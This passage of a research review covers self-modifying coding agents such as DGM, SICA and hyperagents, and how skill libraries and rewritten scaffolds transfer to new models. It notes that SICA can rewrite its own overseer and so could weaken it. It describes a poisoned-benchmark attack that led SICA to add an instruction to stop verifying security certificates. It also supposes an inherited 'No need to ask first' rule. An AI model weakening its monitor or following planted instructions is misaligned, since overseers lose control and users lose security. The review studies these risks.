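This difference is often large, and it can be positive or negative, so skills, like edits to the scaffold's code, can alter behavior while the weights stay fixed. To find out whether the effect outlasts the model, researchers would have to measure the same difference with the new weights:

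S(θ′, Σ₀ + L) − S(θ′, Σ₀)

How much a skill helps can depend on the model using it. In SkillsBench, the same human-written skills added 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 but only 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, although both models ran in the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues found that skills written by Opus 4.6 also helped several other models, but this does not show that a particular habit survives retraining. These experiments mostly measured success, so an unwanted habit could persist in a library without affecting the scores.

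In the experiments by Ke and colleagues, agents based on GPT-5 used almost none of the skills available to them, while Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82% when it had only the skills relevant to each task. An instruction in a skill file that one model never opens may therefore have no visible effect until a user upgrades to a model that reads it.

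## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some agents edit the program that runs them, including its prompts, its tools and the loop that calls the model. Building a skill library leaves that program unchanged. In both kinds of experiment, researchers usually freeze the model's weights.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests changes to an agent's code where Schmidhuber's design would demand a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent. This agent had a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. DGM keeps agents in an archive and adds to it by repeating six steps:

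1. Choose a parent. DGM draws an agent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Read a failure. DGM picks a random benchmark task that the parent failed. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the attempt, including the results of tests that the parent could not see.
3. Propose a change. The same model describes a new feature that should improve the agent in general and not just on that task.
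4. Edit the code. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
5. Test the child. It attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then about 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempt 200.
6. Keep or discard the child. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. This is deliberate, because a change that lowers the score at first may become useful after further changes. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

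Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the weight of each agent in the draw as

weight = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here, s is the agent's score between 0 and 1, c is its number of children, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20% of its tasks.

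The agents can rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures, but they cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Those are part of a surrounding program that stays the same.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, with one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% for the initial agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 results used older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Xia, Han and colleagues found in *RRSI* (2026) that an ordinary scaffold with Claude Opus 4.8 solves 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification.

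Two other versions of DGM each lacked one part. In one, the initial agent did all the editing, so a child that had become better at coding never edited its own code. This version's best agent solved 39% of the SWE-bench tasks, according to Rong He. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. It peaked at 23%, barely above the starting score. The public logs contain only one run of each version per benchmark, but the gap between 23% and the full DGM's 50% is large.

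Many of DGM's edits were ordinary software improvements. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file. They could also make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model choose the best result.

### Do failures direct the edits?

DGM's second and third steps suggest that the agent improves by diagnosing its mistakes. Rong He tested this in October 2026 with the logs of six DGM runs. DGM picks the failed task at random, so the parent's other failures serve as a comparison group. If the log guides the edit, the child should solve the task in the log more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

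If a child solves 5 of the 40 tasks that its parent failed, a task drawn at random from those 40 has a 12.5% chance of being one the child solved. Adding up these chances over the 145 edits in the analysis gives 16.4 expected repairs if the log had no influence, and the actual number was 12. The children solved the task in the log 8.3% of the time and their parents' other failures 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. If the log had raised the repair rate by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected this about 89% of the time.

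The edits may still have been useful. The reasoning model had instructions to propose general improvements, and early in one run three different failures led it to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines. Such a tool might help equally with every failure, in which case the comparison would show no difference.

Most edits had mixed effects, though. On SWE-bench, a typical DGM edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and the average gain was 1.1 points. In simulated runs where edits did not improve scores on average, choosing parents by DGM's rules still produced a best agent with a median score of 51%, close to the 50% in the real run. Without the archive, the simulation reached 24% and the real run 23%. Selection among random changes could therefore explain DGM's progress. However, the simulation's settings came from the same real runs, so the match does not rule out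 other explanations.

Self-editing did produce working children more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced one, compared with 33% when the initial agent did all the editing. On Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. The logs contained no evidence that better agents made better edits, but the higher share of working children gave DGM more agents to choose from.

Failures can guide edits in other settings. In an experiment where small models revised their own written instructions, Qwen3-4B repaired a failed question 20 points more often after seeing that question than after seeing a similar one. For Phi-4-mini the difference was 7 points and could be due to chance. Agents that revised the code of their tools showed no such benefit.

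Another experiment shows that a bad instruction can remain in effect after a model tries to correct it. Rong He gave Qwen3-4B a rule to write counts in words, so that it answered "five" where the test expected "5". The model then made 12 separate revisions, each after seeing the correct answer and a failure caused by the rule. None removed the rule's effect. In six cases, the model concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when following it had made the answer wrong. The prompt for these revisions asked the model to keep rules about the format of the final answer, but even with that restriction relaxed, the model fixed the problem in only 1 of 11 cases.

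### How much of itself an agent can rewrite

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), has a simpler rule for choosing a parent. The best agent so far always makes the next edit. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and a penalty for running out of time. The formula can favor a less accurate agent. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks at an average of $2 and 100 seconds gets about 0.617, while one that solves 40% at $1 and 60 seconds gets 0.625.

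SICA can edit all of its own code, including its prompts, tools and helper agents. It can also edit its overseer, a model that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. The overseer can cancel the agent's work. Robeyns and colleagues present the overseer as a safety measure, but an agent that can rewrite its overseer could also weaken it.

Over 15 iterations, SICA, running mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified from 17% to a peak of 53%, though the rate fell to 27% at iteration 13. The agent wrote tools for editing only part of a file and a tool for finding definitions in Python code. Robeyns and colleagues note that their five-minute limit probably lowered the initial scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. Some of the rise therefore reflects the agent finishing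 within the time limit rather than becoming able to solve harder problems.

DGM and SICA both improve an agent's coding, which may help with later self-modifications because editing an agent is also coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would not work for most other tasks. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The paper also notes that DGM uses a fixed step to turn failures into proposals, which limits how DGM can improve.

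A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own part, so the system can change how it produces its next version. In experiments, hyperagents gave themselves a lasting memory and records of past performance to use in later edits. Some developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and their meta agents could then produce better agents for a different task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Files can thus preserve methods for making further changes as well as for doing a task.

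| System | What the agent can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Its prompts, tools and procedures | Weights, archive, choice of parent, step that writes proposals |
| SICA | All of its code, including the overseer | Weights, rule that the best agent edits next |
| Hyperagents | All of its code, including the procedure for making new versions | Weights, evaluation and, in the main experiments, choice of parent |

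### Gains on other tasks

An agent that edits its scaffold to do well on a benchmark may learn only that benchmark rather than something general. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with small edits and a strict test. A model attempts one set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes several edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system tests each edit on these tasks and on a second set whose failures the model never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

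The researchers tested three models on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and work across several apps (AppWorld). These are the overall success rates before and after:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
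| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

All nine combinations also improved on the second set of tasks alone. However, the system used those tasks to decide which edits to keep, so it favored edits that happened to do well on them. The smallest gain on the second set, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, was one more success in 66 attempts. The larger gains are more convincing, but testing on tasks that weren't used to choose the edits would give better evidence.

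Ren and colleagues provide such evidence. In 2026 they reran DGM with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks on which their own method reached 85.6%. DGM did slightly better, rising from 60.0% to 86.7%, but the gain did not carry over to two other benchmarks. Its agents' success rate went from 64.0% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 64.0% to 62.7% on Polyglot. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, the agent that DGM developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. Better file-editing tools may have helped the older model on almost all tasks, while the newer one had less to gain from them.

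The method that Ren and colleagues published in November 2026 doesn't use benchmark scores to guide its edits. In each generation, the agent tries seven changes in separate copies of its code and combines the compatible ones. One combination let the agent read all of a command's output and told it whether the command had failed. The resulting agent improved on the other benchmarks too, reaching 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot. It took about 5 hours to develop, compared with 43 for DGM.

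In a variant, Ren and colleagues kept the seven copies but chose the one that scored best on 30 of the Pro tasks. This raised the success rate on the Pro tasks to 91.7%, but the rate on Polyglot was only 62.0%, below the initial agent's. They ran this variant only once, but the result fits the idea that selection by score favors edits that suit the particular benchmark. Their own method also worked with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a different initial scaffold. The success rate rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on the Pro tasks, by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and by 6 points on Polyglot.

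Xia and colleagues found the same problem outside coding. They ran several scaffold-improvement methods with Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 tasks from a legal-work benchmark, then tested the resulting scaffolds on three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used for improvement | Average on the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
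| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

The four earlier methods all raised the score on the legal tasks, but two of them lowered the average on the other tasks. RRSI, the researchers' own method, gained the least on the legal tasks and the most on the others. It limits how many changes an edit can contain, and a model rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. It accepts a large increase in cost only if the gain is bigger than chance would explain, and it tries to remove parts that have stopped helping. Over 20 rounds, RRSI accepted only four changes. A second run from the same starting point gave nearly the same average, 43.7.

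Other evidence is mixed. *ModularRSI* (2026) developed scaffolds on tasks from outside the benchmarks and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 76.4%. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which uses games to test how far improvements carry over to unfamiliar conditions, found inconsistent gains from existing methods. A scaffold can evidently preserve both generally useful procedures and habits that help only on the tasks where the agent developed them.

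### Which edits become code and which become instructions

Xia and colleagues compared scaffolds that contained very different kinds of edits. Meta-Harness added a compulsory 730-word working method that closely followed the grading scheme for the legal tasks. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI added a reminder to check coverage and depth, along with three small programs that read the finished file and report what is missing, such as a figure from the source documents. Much of the added text suited only legal work, but these programs could work on any written report.

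Code can be just as specific to a benchmark as text, so this comparison does not show that code always generalizes better. But code usually leaves fewer decisions to the model.

Many edits combine code and instructions. In one accepted edit from *Self-Harness*, MiniMax M2.5 switched on a limit in its own scaffold:

```
"enabled": True,
"max_total_tool_messages": 50,
"instruction": "You appear to be stuck in a tool loop. ..."
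```

The scaffold counts the messages from tools and adds the warning when the count reaches 50. The model cannot prevent this, but it can ignore the warning. Another edit is only an instruction to the model to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible.

The following edits leave progressively less to the model:

| Edit | What the scaffold determines | What the model determines |
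|---|---|---|
| Instruction to create the output file early (Self-Harness) | The text is in the prompt | Whether to follow it |
| Warning after 50 tool messages (Self-Harness) | When the warning appears | Whether to change course |
| Tool for replacing a piece of text (DGM) | How the replacement works | When to use it and what to replace |
| Several attempts at each task (DGM) | That there is more than one attempt | The content of each attempt and the final choice |
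| Check of the finished file (RRSI) | When the check runs and what it reports | How to repair the file |
| Search for a project's tests (Ren and colleagues) | The whole search | Nothing in this step |

The same system can edit both code and instructions. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes DGM as writing code and SICA as changing the instructions for its coding agent. But Robeyns and colleagues report that SICA also wrote new tools, so the difference does not hold for every run. In an attack that used a poisoned benchmark to influence SICA's edits, the agent wrote code that recognized certain tasks involving secure connections and added an instruction to stop verifying security certificates. The code determined when the instruction appeared, but the attack still depended on the model following it.

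Scaffold code that takes a decision away from the model can help when the model tends to make that decision badly, but it can hinder a better model. SICA gained little on difficult mathematics and science questions, where it could pass the problem to o3-mini. o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps the agent had added to encourage careful reasoning interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

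## Do the gains survive a change of model?

An agent develops its skills and scaffold while running on a particular model, so they may work better with that model than with any other. For instance, SICA's added reasoning steps seem to have hindered o3-mini. To measure how much of the benefit depends on the original model, researchers freeze the skills or scaffold and rerun the tasks with another model.

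### Comparing three scores

A complete test needs three scores, all from the new model. One is its score with no artifact, meaning no skills or only the initial scaffold. Another is its score with a transferred artifact, which the agent produced with the old model. The last is its score with a native artifact, which the agent produced by the same method with the new model. The share of the native gain that the old artifact still delivers is then

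retained share = (transferred − none) / (native − none)

All three scores exist for GPT-5.2 in the work on CoEvoSkills, the method in which one session of a model writes a skill and another tests its output. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 solved 29.6% of the 85 tasks without skills, 65.0% with skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and 69.8% with its own:

(65.0 − 29.6) / (69.8 − 29.6) = 35.4 / 40.2 ≈ 0.88

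The skills from Opus therefore gave GPT-5.2 about 88% of the benefit of its own. The missing 4.8 points amount to about four tasks.

The retained share is negative if the old artifact makes the new model worse, and it exceeds 100% if the old artifact helps the new model more than the one the new model wrote itself. The share is also unreliable when the native gain is small. If a native artifact adds only 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point in the transferred score changes the share by 50 percentage points.

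To get a native score, researchers must rerun the whole development process with the new model, and most have not. Their results show whether an old artifact helps a new model, but not how much better an artifact developed with the new model would be.

These studies measure task scores after a change of model. They do not test conduct, such as whether the agent asks before deleting files, and they do not retrain a model to remove a behavior.

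### Skills from Opus in six other models

Six models, including GPT-5.2, received the skills from Opus 4.6. The scaffolds differed too, so each row compares one model in one scaffold with and without the skills.

| Model | Scaffold | No skills | Skills from Opus 4.6 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (native) | Claude Code | 30.6% | 71.1% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 29.6% | 65.0% | 35.4 |
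| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 20.0% | 63.1% | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-2 | 10.4% | 54.5% | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | Terminus-2 | 8.4% | 50.8% | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Terminus-2 | 13.0% | 48.8% | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Terminus-2 | 4.9% | 43.1% | 38.2 |

Every model gained between 35 and 44 points from the skills, and the weaker models gained about as much as the stronger ones. Opus still led Mistral Large 3 by 28.0 points with skills, compared with 25.7 without them. Mistral solved only one task in twenty without the skill files, so almost everything the agent achieved with that model depended on them.

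Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skills capture the structure of the tasks rather than the peculiarities of Opus. This is plausible, but the test favored transfer because the other models attempted the same tasks Opus had developed the skills on. For example, the script for finding a planet's orbital period does the same calculation for any model that runs it correctly. The background documents that Opus had read probably account for some of the gain here too. The results are good evidence that a new model can reuse another model's solution, but weaker evidence that it can apply another model's general advice to a new task.

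### Rewritten scaffolds with other models

Changes to a scaffold usually have to help with many tasks, so they are less likely to contain a finished solution. Their gains are also more uneven after a change of model.

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM's best agents with models that had not been used to score them. On SWE-bench, where DGM had developed and scored its agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini solved 23.0% of the tasks with the initial agent and 33.0% with the improved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, a gain of 40.5 points, compared with 30 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

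This swap is the most like an ordinary update, since a later model from the same company replaced an earlier one. The two Claude models scored about the same in the initial agent, so a user who upgraded the model without the new scaffold would have seen no benefit on these tasks.

In the Polyglot run, by contrast, little of the gain carried over to other models. DGM had scored its agents with o3-mini, and the resulting agent raised that model's score by 16.5 points. The same agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The paper counts these results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points could easily be chance.

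Two later methods try to avoid changes that help only in a narrow setting. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started GPT-5.4 with a short prompt and a single tool for running shell commands. Its system, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. New abilities must be added as executable code, and advice can go only into the prompt or the agent's memory. After a failure, the system prompts GPT-5.4 to identify where the scaffold hindered its work, once before revealing the result and once after. It keeps a reported problem only if the log of the attempt supports it.

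HarnessCompass developed its scaffold on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the other 450, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 51.6% to 60.4%, while an earlier method called AHE reached 54.7% with four times as many rounds of editing. With the scaffold unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 70.2% to 73.6% on the same 450 tasks and from 70.0% to 73.8% on all 500. A scaffold built partly from one model's feedback therefore also helped another model, but the gain was less than half as large.

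*ModularRSI* divides the scaffold into five parts: running the main loop, using tools, handling their output, managing the conversation history, and deciding when a task is finished. The agent improves each part separately by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, then combines the results and repairs conflicts between them. When the agent could edit all five parts together, a similar amount of work left the scaffold worse than at the start.

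The scaffold that the agent developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised that model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.57% to 52.43%. The researchers ran each of the benchmark's 89 tasks three times, so the gain was 13 more successes in 267 attempts. When they used the same scaffold without further changes on other models, MiniMax-2.5 had nine more successes and GLM-5.2 had six more. The 95% confidence intervals for all three gains exclude zero, but the transferred gains are small.

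| Scaffold and benchmark | Gain for the original model | New model | Scores before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 30.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | o3-mini | 23.0% → 33.0% | 10.0 |
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 30.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% → 59.5% | 40.5 |
| DGM, Polyglot | 16.5 (o3-mini) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% → 33.3% | 1.3 |
| DGM, Polyglot | 16.5 (o3-mini) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% → 36.8% | 1.2 |
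| HarnessCompass, SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 (GPT-5.4) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% → 73.8% | 3.8 |
| ModularRSI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.86 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | MiniMax-2.5 | 41.57% → 44.94% | 3.37 |
| ModularRSI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.86 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | GLM-5.2 | 59.55% → 61.80% | 2.25 |

None of the seven swaps turned a gain into a loss, but in six of them the new model gained less than the original. Luck may explain part of the shortfall. DGM picked its best SWE-bench agent for its high score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of that score would probably have disappeared on a retest with the same model. No native scores exist for these pairs of scaffold and model, so nobody can calculate a retained share.

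### When old files make the new model worse

The evidence is less encouraging for skills from public collections. In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in three scaffolds on 118 tasks, each with at least one published skill. The skills lowered performance on 15% of tasks overall, on 7% with Claude Opus 4.6, and on 25% with the much smaller Qwen3-30B. On 87% of tasks, at least one model did no better with the skill than without it.

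One of these skills recommends PptxGenJS, a programming library for making slides. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got full marks with the skill. Devstral-small, a small model from Mistral, treated the library as a command-line program and kept issuing commands that failed. Without the skill, it chose a different library and scored 95 out of 100. The skill contained no error, but its author assumed the reader would know that PptxGenJS is a library.

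The experiment shows that the same skill file can help one model and harm another, which is the main danger in changing models. It does not compare skills an agent wrote for itself with skills transferred from another model, because the tested agents had not written any of these skills.

The amount of detail in a skill can affect how well it works for a different model. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote the same principles in concise, moderate and detailed versions, and tested them on four Qwen3 models of different sizes doing household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The smallest model did best with the moderate version and the two largest with the detailed one. Qwen3-8B did best with no skills at all. Without them, it often solved the task in a short series of actions, but the skills made it explore and deliberate more than it needed to.

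The researchers then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrite the moderate version for each of the four models and test the rewrites over many rounds. If the shared library counts as transferred and the adapted one as native, the retained share can be calculated from their scores:

| Model | No skills | Shared library | Adapted library | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 20% |
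| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 57.9% | −28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 17% |

These shares are far below the 88% for GPT-5.2, but comparing the shared library with the adapted ones is unfair to the shared library, because the adapted libraries had been through many rounds of testing in this environment. The low shares partly reflect that extra testing and not just a better fit. Qwen3-8B did worse with the shared skills than with none, so its negative result does not depend on the adapted library.

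Rewritten scaffolds can lose their benefit too. In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared their own method for improving agents with four others. In their method, Claude Code edits another agent's scaffold and decides which tasks to run, how often to repeat them and when to stop. Each method developed a scaffold with Claude Opus, and the researchers then ran it unchanged with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. On τ³-bench, a test of customer service at a bank, several of the other methods' gains shrank or reversed.

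The rival scaffolds' gains were small to begin with. Opus attempted each of the 29 tasks in the τ³-bench test set three times. It succeeded in 29 of the 87 attempts with the initial scaffold, 31 or 32 with the rival scaffolds, and 45 with FreeEvolve's. The rivals' lead was so small that chance could explain a reversal. With cheaper models, FreeEvolve's scaffold kept an average advantage of 5.3 points over the initial one across the four combinations of benchmark and model, compared with 18.4 points for Opus on τ³-bench. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers can improve a scaffold with a strong model and then run it with a cheaper one. That seems right, but the benefit will probably be smaller.

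### What decides the outcome

An artifact helps a new model most if it makes up for a weakness that the old and new models share. This would explain DGM's contrasting results. On SWE-bench, all three models scored between 19% and 23% in the initial agent, so its crude file-editing tool probably limited all of them. On Polyglot, both Claude models already scored higher in the initial agent than o3-mini did in the improved one, so they seem not to have needed whatever the new code did for o3-mini.

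In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes, but o3-mini's benchmark results determined which changes looked successful. A model can therefore gain almost nothing from code it wrote if that code was selected using another model's performance. How well a scaffold suits a model may depend more on whether that model was used to test it than on whether that model wrote it.

The results for HarnessCompass fit the same explanation. GPT-5.4 improved most on the software projects where it had done badly with the initial scaffold. Its success rate on Sphinx rose from 35.2% to 58.0%, while on scikit-learn it started at 73.4% and hardly improved. Sonnet 4.6 started at 70.0% overall, so it had fewer failures to fix. But it also fixed a smaller proportion of them, about 13% compared with 19% for GPT-5.4, which suggests some edits dealt with problems particular to GPT-5.4.

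A new model also has to be able to use what it inherits. Devstral-small lacked knowledge it needed to use the slide-making skill. A more capable model may not benefit either, because it may have a better method of its own. In ALFWorld, the larger model did not benefit more: Qwen3-4B gained a little from the shared library, while Qwen3-8B lost 7 points.

Code is often easier to transfer than advice because it leaves less for the model to interpret. This may be one reason the CoEvoSkills packages, which include tested scripts, worked in every model. But a script also needs the right software to be installed. When Chen and colleagues removed a required library in two SkVM tasks, the two Qwen models' success rates fell to between 33% and 67%. Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time by finding and installing what was missing, but it produced over 50% more output in doing so.

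The rest of the scaffold can matter as much as the model. In one SkVM task, Gemini 3 Flash got full marks with a scheduling skill in a minimal scaffold and zero with the same skill in OpenCode, a coding agent with a much longer prompt. The longer prompt led it to misspell a field name in its output, which made the file unreadable. If a company changes its model and its scaffold at the same time, it may blame the new model for a failure that the new scaffold caused.

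The ability of the model that wrote the scaffold also matters. Kong and colleagues kept Opus 4.8 as the model in the bank's customer-service agent and varied the model that improved the scaffold. The success rate started at 33.3%. Haiku 4.5 failed to improve it (32.2%), while Sonnet 4.6 raised it to 47.1% and Opus 4.8 to 51.7%. The results did not strictly follow ability, since Opus 4.6 reached only 40.2%, and with 29 tasks the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a weak model might do better with a strong model's files than with any it could write itself.

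Developers can also adapt old files to the new model instead of discarding them. SkVM tests a model on 26 basic abilities, such as writing shell commands or following a multi-step procedure, and compares the results with what a skill requires. One model could not work out relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder, so SkVM put the full paths into that model's copy of a slide-making skill. Across all the models, the adapted skills lowered performance on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the originals.

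Rewriting the skills once is not always enough. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro adapted the ALFWorld library for Qwen3-8B in one attempt, without testing the result, the success rate was 27.1%, still below the 32.1% without skills. Yu and colleagues got the large improvement only by running the model, studying its failures and revising the skills repeatedly.

Adapting a skill to a new model could preserve unwanted instructions along with useful knowledge. To keep the skill's original intent, SkVM first adds examples or makes instructions more explicit, and switches to a different method only when that will not work. If the old model had written "No need to ask first" into a skill, this process might restate the instruction in a form that the new model follows more reliably.

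## Do habits and memories survive a change of model?

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that models with the same success rate on coding tasks can change the code along different paths. A new model might therefore match the old model's score while working quite differently, or keep the old way of working and score worse. To find out whether a habit persists, researchers have to measure it directly, for example by counting how often the agent mentions the budget while shopping.

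### A new model with an old history

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) counted habits in agents that changed models partway through a long job. Each job had several sessions that depended on one another. In Web Shopping, the agent bought six compatible products on a shared budget. In Travel Planning, it added travelers to a group's itinerary one at a time. In Web Search, it answered a chain of questions leading up to a difficult final one.

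The researchers swapped models after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. The new model received the full history, including the old model's reasoning, tool calls and results, while the scaffold stayed the same. They tested three pairs of models, swapping in both directions: Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B. For comparison, each model also did whole jobs by itself.

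They measured the change in a habit as

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here X is the old model and Y is the new one. The rates v_X and v_Y are how often each model shows the habit when it has done all the sessions itself, and v_X→Y is how often Y shows it after inheriting X's history.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model mentions the budget in 20% of its steps and the new model in 60%. After inheriting the old model's history, the new model mentions it in 30%:

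π = (30 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.75

The new model has moved three quarters of the way to the old model's habit. A π of 0 means the history made no difference, and a π of 1 means the new model behaves like the old one. A negative π means the new model moved away from the old one, and a π above 1 means it overshot. The measure is unreliable when the two models behave almost alike to begin with, so Choi and colleagues left those cases out.

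These are some of the results for the two Qwen models in Web Shopping:

| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | π, 27B with 4B's history | π, 4B with 27B's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search query | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Steps that mention checking something | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Steps that mention the budget or prices | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Sessions that repeat an identical search | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
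| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

When the larger model took over from the smaller one, its queries shrank from about 8 words to 4.5. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, its queries grew from about 4 words to 8. The larger model also began to end sessions without buying anything, which it almost never did on its own. Habits also carried over between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, so the effect does not require a large difference in ability.

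The list of habits is selective. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed the habits after reading the records, they were counted using fixed rules, and the researchers mostly kept those that clearly distinguished the two Qwen models. The results show that many visible habits can carry over, but not what share of all behavior does.

### Effects on success, and their cause

Taking over from a weaker model usually lowered the new model's success rate in the remaining sessions, and taking over from a stronger one raised it:

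| Model after the swap | Earlier sessions done by | Web Shopping | Travel Planning | Web Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | itself | 62.1% | 51.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 28.5% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek | itself | 62.4% | 57.8% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.6% | 44.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | itself | 12.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 26.1% | 12.3% |
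| Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek | 42.2% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

One explanation is that the new model inherits the old one's mistakes. If the old model bought the wrong camera, the new model may be unable to find a lens that fits. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every earlier session. For the Qwen pair in Web Shopping, this left 45 of the 150 jobs. The larger model's loss shrank from 33.4 points to 14.5, and the smaller model's gain shrank from 34.6 to 23.5. For DeepSeek in Travel Planning, a loss of 13.4 points shrank to 0.6. Earlier mistakes seem to explain much of the damage in some cases, but not all of it.

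Even matched runs can differ, since two agents that both fail a session may buy different wrong products and have different amounts of money left. The researchers caution that the shifts in habits are consistent with the changes in success but do not establish that one caused the other. The evidence that inherited sessions change a model's habits is stronger than the evidence that those habits change its scores.

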